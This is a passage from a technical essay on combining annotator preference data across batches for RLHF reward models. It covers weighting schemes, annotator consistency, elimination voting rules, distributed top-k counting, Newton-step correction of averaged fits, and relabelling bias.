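A separate baseline for each batch makes sense when the batch affects how hard the reference is to beat, but not how A compares with B. For example, batch 2 might contain prompts that the reference model handles well. The gap between A and B should then be about the same in every batch, which we can check. A and B must also both appear in enough batches to link the batches, since a reference with a different reward in each batch can't serve as a common point of comparison.

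The correction is wrong if the responses determine the batch. Suppose someone sorts the comparisons afterwards, putting responses that annotators finished in batch 1 and those they abandoned in batch 2. Annotators finished 100 of A's 110 responses but only 10 of B's. If A's main advantage is being readable, a separate baseline for each batch removes that advantage, and the pooled 74% is the better summary. The numbers are the same in both cases, so whether to correct or pool depends on how the batches were formed.

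Direct comparisons between A and B avoid the paradox for that pair, because their margins add.

### Choosing the weights

Adding counts gives every judgment the same weight, so the batches with the most judgments have the most influence. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) separates the collected comparisons from the quantity of interest, an average score over prompts. Batches need a similar distinction between how many judgments each one contains and how much weight it should get. If both batches in the two-style example get equal weight, B beats the reference 55% of the time on average and A beats it 45% of the time.

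Suppose 20 annotators in one country make 50 judgments each and choose A over B 60% of the time. In a second country, 80 annotators make five judgments each and choose A 45% of the time. The first country has 5 million inhabitants and the second has 45 million. A wins if the first country's batch has more than a third of the total weight.

| Equal weight for each | First batch's weight | Share for A | Winner |
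|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 71% | 56% | A |
| Annotator | 20% | 48% | B |
| Batch | 50% | 52.5% | A |
| Inhabitant | 10% | 46.5% | B |

Weighting by judgment is the most precise choice if everyone has the same preferences apart from noise. If people's preferences differ, it gives more influence to annotators who made more judgments. Weighting by annotator gives each person one vote, but it counts an opinion based on five judgments as much as one based on 50.

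Giving each batch equal weight suits organisations that have agreed to share control equally, but it makes the answer depend on the grouping. If the second country's data is split into three batches with the same preferences, the first batch's weight falls to a quarter and B wins.

Weighting by population is best if the model should serve the public and the annotators represent their countries. The relevant population may be the product's users rather than all inhabitants. Population weighting is noisier, because it puts 90% of the weight on 400 judgments. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of A's share is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 when every judgment counts equally.

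None of these choices prevents exact merging. We can multiply each judgment's term in the log-likelihood by its weight, and the weighted counts and gradients still add across batches. The organisations have to agree on the weights first. Weighting by annotator also requires IDs that match between batches, so that no annotator is counted twice.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Developers could also give more weight to reliable annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether annotations reflect stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 17% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points when the prompts made the same request in different words.

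Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected that second dataset for *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. This is similar to the shuffling check, applied to one annotator at a time.

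They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority label for each prompt, with a cutoff of 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 with the less consistent half. The abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of labels, but 17 prompts are only 11%. The higher figure roughly matches the two counts combined, 28 of 150.

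Some of these changes may be noise. If annotators split 60–40 on a prompt, a random group of five would choose the minority's label by majority vote 32% of the time. Splitting the annotators into random halves would show how many labels change by chance. Noise is less likely to explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average.

The measure is also debatable because prompts within a theme range from mild to severe. An annotator who notices the difference will give more varied ratings than one who rates the whole theme as harmful. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may be distinguishing more carefully between prompts, which could also explain their lower average ratings.

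The 13-point difference suggests that if one vendor removes inconsistent annotators and another doesn't, their batches may differ even if both recruited from the same population. Filtering also shifts the result towards stricter judgments, so it is partly a choice about whose opinions count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which measures consistency more directly than variation within a theme does.

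### When several responses are acceptable

A project that keeps only one winner per prompt loses information even when judgments are stable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysian participants three responses to each prompt and asked whether each was acceptable. Participants could accept any number of them, including none. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset.

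On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A single-winner rule discards all but one of them, which can make the others look much less popular than they are:

| Response position | Prompts won | Prompts with majority acceptance | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

C wins only 14 prompts, although most of its judges accept it on 73. Tie-breaking may explain part of this gap, since 44 prompts have no unique winner. If the rule broke ties alphabetically, that would also help explain why A wins more prompts than B despite fewer acceptances.

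The 79% figure is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgment were an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses. The figure therefore doesn't show that participants shared particular views about which responses were acceptable. Chua and colleagues have better evidence for that in the written reasons, which often defend a discarded response from a coherent local or practical point of view.

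If a label names only the winner, it is impossible to distinguish an acceptable runner-up from a response that everyone rejected. Counting how many people accept each response preserves this distinction, and the counts can be added across batches.

### Whether to merge at all

Some researchers think groups with different values shouldn't share one reward. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Both answers are reasonable, but a single target rewards only one. Adding annotators wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely which answer is more popular.

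*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such disagreement among annotators on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In hand-classified samples, most disagreements involved length, format, an ambiguous prompt or similar matters, rather than mistakes. Standard reward models still favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. If half the users want a 50-word answer and half want 350 words, a merged reward will disappoint many of them, while separate rewards could satisfy both groups.

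This argument is strongest when a system can give different people different responses. But a public leaderboard needs one ranking, and a company may need one policy on dangerous requests. Refusing to merge the groups' preferences in these cases leaves the decision to someone else, perhaps whoever picks the group that the system will follow. A group-aware rule for combining rewards may be a better compromise.

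It is also hard to know which groups to separate. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, a separate model for each demographic group would probably miss much of the disagreement. Tailoring safety models to individual annotators improved predictions significantly, but it requires enough judgments from each person.

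The shuffling check can help in choosing between separate reward models and a merged one. If the real groups differ no more than random ones, separate models gain little and each has less data. If the real groups differ much more than random ones, and the system can serve them separately, the case for a merged model is weak.

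## What a second round can recover

Organisations can often repair a bad merge after the batch results are in. The easiest repair is to recount numbers the server already holds. Collecting more counts or gradients from the batches takes extra communication, and collecting new judgments from annotators also takes time and money.

### Recounting with the same margins

Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule repeat the Borda count, removing weak options after each count. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest Borda score, while Nanson's rule removes every option at or below the average score. Both rules then recount the ballots without the removed options, and stop when one option remains or all the remaining options tie.

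Suppose, as in the near-copy example, that three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, where C is the copy of B. Borda gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B wins. Only C scores below the average of 5, so both rules remove only C. In the recount, A beats B 3–2. A is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five annotators put it first.

If the server already has the margins from each batch, it can do this recount on its own. Ranking the options by the sum of their margins gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score, and the average sum is zero. Here the sums are 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C. Removing C subtracts A's margin of 1 and B's margin of 5 against C, leaving A with 1 and B with −1.

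Borda totals alone don't determine who wins after an option is removed. If three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the totals are 6, 7 and 2, and A beats B 3–2 once C is removed. If two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C and one ranks them C, B, A, the totals are the same, but B beats A 3–2. With only totals, every batch would have to be recounted after each removal, up to eight times for ten options under Baldwin's rule, whereas 45 pairwise margins per batch are enough for every round. Counting by hand is also laborious. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) cites research that Marquette, Michigan, repealed Nanson's rule in 1933 because the count was too complex.

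Goto and Nakada study all rules that repeatedly use the current Borda scores to decide which options to remove, and that always remove the lowest-scoring option. They prove that such a rule always elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if it never removes an option with an above-average score. A Condorcet winner beats every other remaining option, so its margins add up to more than zero and its score is above average in every recount.

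The two sets of five ballots show why the condition is necessary. A and B both score above average, and their totals are the same in both sets, but A is the Condorcet winner in one set and B in the other. A rule that uses only the totals can't remove either of them without risking removing the Condorcet winner.

According to Goto and Nakada, Smith showed in 1973 that Borda is the only scoring rule that provides this guarantee when used for elimination. Instant-runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, eliminated the Condorcet winner, A, in the earlier example of 26 pooled ballots. Borda gives A 34 points, B 26 and C 18 on the same ballots, so Baldwin's rule removes C, and A then beats B 17–9.

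Within the family, Baldwin's rule removes as few options as possible at each count, and Nanson's removes as many as it can without risking the removal of a Condorcet winner. The two rules can elect different options when majorities cycle. For example, two ballots of ABC, one of BCA and two of CAB give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. Baldwin's rule removes B, and C then beats A 3–2. Nanson's rule also removes C, whose score equals the average, and so elects A. Goto and Nakada also analyse a strict version of Nanson's rule, which removes only options below the average and elects C here, as Baldwin's does.

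How a rule treats average scores also matters when pairs of options tie, which is common with an even number of annotators. If an option beats at least one rival and loses to none, Baldwin's rule and the strict version always keep it among the winners, but Nanson's rule may not.

### What elimination gives up

Since these rules elect Condorcet winners, they can't satisfy reinforcement. The earlier nine-ballot example shows where it breaks.

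| | Borda points for A, B, C | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 6, 6, 6 | 2–4 |
| Group Y | 5, 4, 0 | 2–1 |
| Pooled | 11, 10, 6 | 4–5 |

All three options tie in group X, so adding it to group Y doesn't change the differences between their Borda scores. The rule therefore removes C first in both group Y and the pool. Once C is removed, group X adds a 4–2 majority for B over A, which changes the winner from A in group Y to B in the pool. Goto and Nakada use a similar pair of groups to prove that no rule in their family, including those that sometimes remove a Condorcet winner, satisfies reinforcement for rankings.

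What survives is a property they call Bottom Consistency, which covers only the options that a rule removes at the current count. For the rules that meet it, including Baldwin's and Nanson's:

- an option that both groups remove is also removed from the pool
- if both groups remove exactly the same options, so does the pool
- a group in which everything ties has no effect on what the pool removes

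This property saves work when the same option has the lowest Borda score in every batch, because the groups can drop that option without comparing totals. They can then recount and check for agreement again, since the property also applies to the remaining options. In the nine-ballot example, this works for C but not for the next removal, because group X would remove A and group Y would remove B. The groups then need to add their margins.

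### Asking for more counts

Groups that reported only the winner of their batch can still find the pooled winner if they kept their counts. Sending all the counts is usually simplest, but when there are many options, a few of the counts may be enough.

Cao and Wang's *Efficient Top-K Query Calculation in Distributed Networks* (2004) presents a three-phase method for finding the objects with the highest total scores across many computers. It works for any non-negative scores that can be added, such as first-place votes or Borda points. To try it, we need only the two batches of nine annotators from the earlier plurality example, in which B won the pool without winning either batch.

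| Phase | Batch 1 sends | Batch 2 sends | Totals at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the leader | A 5 | C 5 | A 5, C 5 |
| 2. Send every count of at least 5/2 | A 5, B 4 | C 5, B 4 | B 8, A 5, C 5 |
| 3. Send exact counts for the remaining candidates | B 4 | B 4 | B 8 |

The threshold of 5/2 is the highest total from phase 1 divided by the number of batches. An option that no batch reports in phase 2 has fewer than 5/2 votes in each batch, so its total is below 5 and it can't beat A or C. After phase 2, A and C each have 5 reported votes and at most 2 more in the batch that didn't report them (batch 2 for A, batch 1 for C). Their totals are at most 7, so B, with 8, is the only candidate left. In this small case the server already has B's exact total and could skip phase 3.

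The older Threshold Algorithm moves down every batch's list one position at a time, so the number of exchanges depends on the data. Cao and Wang's method always finishes after three exchanges. In their simulations, it cut network traffic by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with existing methods, depending on the size of the network.

Yu, Li and colleagues show in *Efficient Processing of Distributed Top-k Queries* that the thresholds needn't be equal. As long as the thresholds add up to the phase 1 total, an option that scores below the threshold on every server can't win. In an example with three servers, the servers send 12 scores in phase 2 if every threshold is 10. They send only 9 if the thresholds are 12, 8 and 10, with the lowest threshold going to the server with the highest scores.

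The method saves least when batches disagree. If ten batches each have a different leader with 50 votes, the highest phase 1 total is 50 and the threshold is 5, so every batch must report nearly all its serious options. If all ten have the same leader, with 50 votes in each, the total is 500 and the threshold is 50.

A runoff among the batch winners can miss the best option. In the plurality example, it would compare only A and C, leaving out B. But if all of A's and C's supporters rank B second, B beats each of them 13–5 head to head. So candidates for a runoff should come from the pooled counts.

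### Exchanging gradients

Counts are less useful when a reward model computes rewards from features. Gradients can be exchanged between batches instead, and for simple models a few rounds are enough to correct a fit obtained by averaging.

The three batches in which A won 98, 20 and 20 of 100 comparisons had an average fitted gap of +0.37, while the pooled gap was −0.16. Newton's method corrects the average by using two numbers from each batch. For a batch with *n* comparisons and *w* wins for A, these are the gradient *g* and the curvature *h*, which measures how fast the gradient falls as the gap *r* grows:

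$$g = w - n\,\sigma(r), \qquad h = n\,\sigma(r)\,(1-\sigma(r))$$

The server adds each of them across batches and updates the gap:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \frac{\sum_b g_b}{\sum_b h_b}$$

At the average gap, the model predicts 59.22 wins for A in each batch. The gradients are therefore 38.78, −39.22 and −39.22, which sum to −39.66. The curvatures sum to 72.45, so the step is −39.66/72.45 ≈ −0.547.

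| | Gap, A minus B | Distance from the pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the fitted gaps | +0.373 | 0.533 |
| After one Newton step | −0.174 | 0.014 |
| After two Newton steps | −0.160 | less than 0.00001 |

The average was a poor starting point. A single step from a gap of zero reaches −0.16, because the gradients there sum to −12 and the curvatures to 75.

A bad starting point can also make Newton's method fail. If A had won all 100 comparisons in batch 1 and the software had capped that batch's gap at 20, the average gap would have been about 5.7. The log-likelihood has so little curvature there that one step would overshoot to about −161. Standard software guards against this by shortening any step that would lower the log-likelihood. The method then reaches the pooled fit from any finite start, if a unique finite fit exists.

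For the general case with many parameters, Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, average the separately fitted parameters and then take one Newton step with the combined gradients and curvatures. They prove that, in large samples, the result is as accurate as the pooled fit. The proof assumes a concave criterion, such as the log-likelihood of logistic regression, and data divided at random into equal parts. It also requires that the number of parts grow no faster than the square root of the number of observations.

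The method was tested on 131,072 simulated observations from a logistic regression with 100 parameters. The table gives the average squared distance between the estimated and true parameters over 50 runs.

| Number of parts | Averaging only | Averaging and one Newton step | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 0.322 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 128 | 1.796 | 0.151 | 0.023 |

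One step removed almost all the extra error when the data was split into 64 parts, but not when it was split into 128, which left each part with only 1,024 observations for 100 parameters. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Estimator for Generalized Linear Models* (2020) proves a similar result when the number of parameters grows with the data, but its guarantee allows fewer parts as the number of parameters increases.

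### Sending gradients without curvatures

With 100 parameters, a gradient contains 100 numbers, but the curvatures form a matrix with 5,050 distinct entries. Jordan, Lee and Yang (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, avoid sending the matrix by using one batch's own data to approximate it. Write L for the average loss over all the data, L₁ for the average loss in batch 1, and *r̄* for the current estimate. Batch 1 then minimises

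$$\tilde L(r) = L_1(r) - r \cdot \left(\nabla L_1(\bar r) - \nabla L(\bar r)\right)$$

The correction gives batch 1's loss the same slope as the pooled loss at *r̄*, but the curvature still comes from batch 1. Minimizing the corrected loss gives the next estimate, and the exchange can be repeated from there. According to Jordan and colleagues, two or three rounds are usually enough to match the accuracy of the pooled fit.

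Their theory assumes that all batches come from the same distribution. *Heterogeneity-aware and communication-efficient distributed statistical inference* (2019) explains that one batch's curvature then approaches the pooled curvature as the data grows. Preference batches often violate this assumption, but for Bradley–Terry models the kind of difference matters, because the curvature at a given set of rewards depends on which responses the annotators compared, not on which ones they chose.

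The batches with 98, 20 and 20 wins all compare the same pair, so their curvatures are identical even though their preferences differ widely. The corrected loss is smallest where σ(r) = 138/300, which is the pooled fit after one round.

Differences in what the batches compare are more harmful. Suppose a reward model has one weight, for response length, and is trained on two equal-sized batches. The responses in each pair differ by one unit of length in batch 1 and by three units in batch 2. When the weight is close to zero, the curvature per comparison is 0.25 in batch 1 and 2.25 in batch 2, so the pooled average is 1.25. If the fitting uses batch 1, each correction is five times too large, so the error changes sign and quadruples in each round. If it uses batch 2, the error shrinks to 44% of its previous size in each round.

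*Communication-efficient Distributed Newton-like Optimization with Gradients and M-estimators* (2022) describes an alternative that doesn't depend on choosing a good batch for the fitting. After each round, the error is at most on the order of the square of the previous error, as with Newton's method on the pooled data.

### Why neural reward models lack the guarantee

These results don't apply to a whole neural network. Its log-likelihood is not concave in the parameters, so a Newton step may make the fit worse. Averaging networks may also give a useless starting point, as it did for the earlier two-unit network. A network may have far more parameters than a batch has judgments. Its curvature matrix is also too large to send, with about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

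Training only a final linear layer on fixed features makes the problem concave again. With 4,096 features, the curvature matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is small compared with the network itself. The batches must still contain enough varied comparisons to determine all 4,096 weights, or a penalty must be added to determine the rest.

For the full network, summing gradients at every training step reproduces pooled training. To reduce communication, projects may instead train a separate copy of the model on each batch for a while before the server averages the parameters. More rounds don't necessarily help. If the copies for the batches with 98, 20 and 20 wins are each trained until they fit their own data, they return to the same three gaps every round, and the average stays at +0.37. If each copy takes only one gradient step of the same size before averaging, the average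 approaches the pooled value of −0.16 over repeated rounds.

### Collecting new judgments

Recounts and gradients can at best reproduce the result of pooling the original judgments. If that result is too uncertain, or nobody has made the comparison that matters, annotators have to provide more judgments.

A real runoff asks annotators to compare the leading options directly. The number of judgments it needs depends mostly on how close the contest is. If 60% of the population prefers one response, about 65 independent judgments give a 95% chance that the majority picks it. The number needed rises to about 270 at 55% and about 1,700 at 52%.

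The choice of annotators matters as much as their number. If only batch 1's annotators voted in a runoff between A and B in the 98/20/20 example, A would almost certainly win again. A runoff should draw annotators from every batch, in proportion to the weights the project has chosen for the merge.

Relabelling can focus on disputed pairs. When 60% of annotators prefer A to B, asking 15 annotators instead of five lowers the chance of a majority for B from 32% to 21%. More labels reduce this sampling noise, but they don't remove real differences of opinion. The earlier study of diverging preferences found that most of the disagreements it classified weren't mistakes.

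The rule for choosing which pairs to relabel must not favour either response. Suppose A and B are equally popular, and a project asks five new annotators only when A loses the first vote. If the new vote replaces the old one, A wins 75% of the time. Adding the new votes to the old ones reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A then wins 56% of the time, B wins 31%, and the rest are ties. Relabelling every 3–2 result, whichever response is ahead, treats both responses equally.

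Extra labels for a pair also increase its weight in a Bradley–Terry fit. A pair that goes from five votes to ten counts twice as much, so the fit may no longer rank the options in the same order as Borda. Giving each of the ten votes half the weight restores the original balance and keeps the more precise estimate of the win rate.

New comparisons can also link batches that share no responses. Suppose A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons in one batch, and C beat D in 60 of 100 in another. To choose between A and C, 100 direct comparisons would estimate the gap between them with a standard error of about 0.20, assuming they are closely matched. Comparing B and D 100 times instead would give an indirect estimate of the same gap with a standard error of about 0.36, because it would also include the error in the original A–B and C–D estimates.

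Repeating old comparisons as shared anchor items can show whether annotators have changed, but it takes many repeats. If A won 70 of 100 comparisons with B in the first round and wins 58 of 100 in the second, its win rate has fallen by 12 percentage points with a standard error of 6.7, which could still be chance.

Another full round of RLHF is different because the updated chatbot writes new responses. New rounds keep the reward model useful for the chatbot's current responses, as in the Meta pipeline described earlier. They don't show what result the original judgments should have given when pooled, unless annotators also judge some of the original responses again.

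### What needs new ballots or a new rule

If a vendor has deleted its votes and kept only the winner, no later request can recover whether A won 5–4 or 9–0. A missing batch of nine plurality votes can change the difference between two options by at most nine, so it can't overturn a lead of ten in the other batches. If the missing votes could change the result, the project needs new judgments from a new sample.

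Recounting short ballots also can't recover a winner that depends on full rankings, as the earlier impossibility result for plurality and instant-runoff showed. A project with 20 models could use Borda to choose a shortlist of four, then ask annotators to rank all four. That would give the plurality winner among those four, which may not be the plurality winner among all 20.

A majority cycle is even harder to resolve, because the preference data may already be complete. For example, if two voters rank the options ABC, one ranks them BCA and two rank them CAB, then A beats B 4–1, B beats C 3–2, and C beats A 3–2. Baldwin's rule elects C, Nanson's rule elects A, and a maximal lottery gives C a 60% chance and A and B 20% each.

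Head-to-head runoffs don't settle the cycle either, because their order decides the winner. If A and B meet first, A beats B and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner. Asking more annotators may show that the cycle was only noise, but if the whole population has these preferences, more data will confirm the cycle. The project team must then choose a rule, preferably before seeing which option each rule elects.

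### Incentives in the first round

Annotators who know that a second round is coming may vote differently in the first. In the same cycle, Baldwin's rule elects C, the last choice of the two annotators who rank A, B, C. If both submit B, A, C instead, B has three of the five first places and wins. Both prefer B to C, so they get a better result by hiding their real first choice.

Goto and Nakada cite a proof that manipulating Baldwin's and Nanson's rules is NP-hard, and a study that found that, with three options, both rules are less open to manipulation than scoring rules. The hardness result offers little protection for short lists, since anyone who knows the other ballots can try all six rankings of three options.

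Paid annotators may not care which response wins, but the organisations that report the batches might. In the threshold method, an organisation that supports A could see that A and C are tied after phase 1, then report no votes for B in phase 2. B's total would fall from 8 to 4, leaving A and C tied at 5. To prevent this, each organisation could publish, before the exchange begins, a cryptographic fingerprint of its full counts, with random data added so that nobody can guess the counts. An auditor could later check the reports against the fingerprint, which would expose counts that changed between rounds but not counts that were false from the start.
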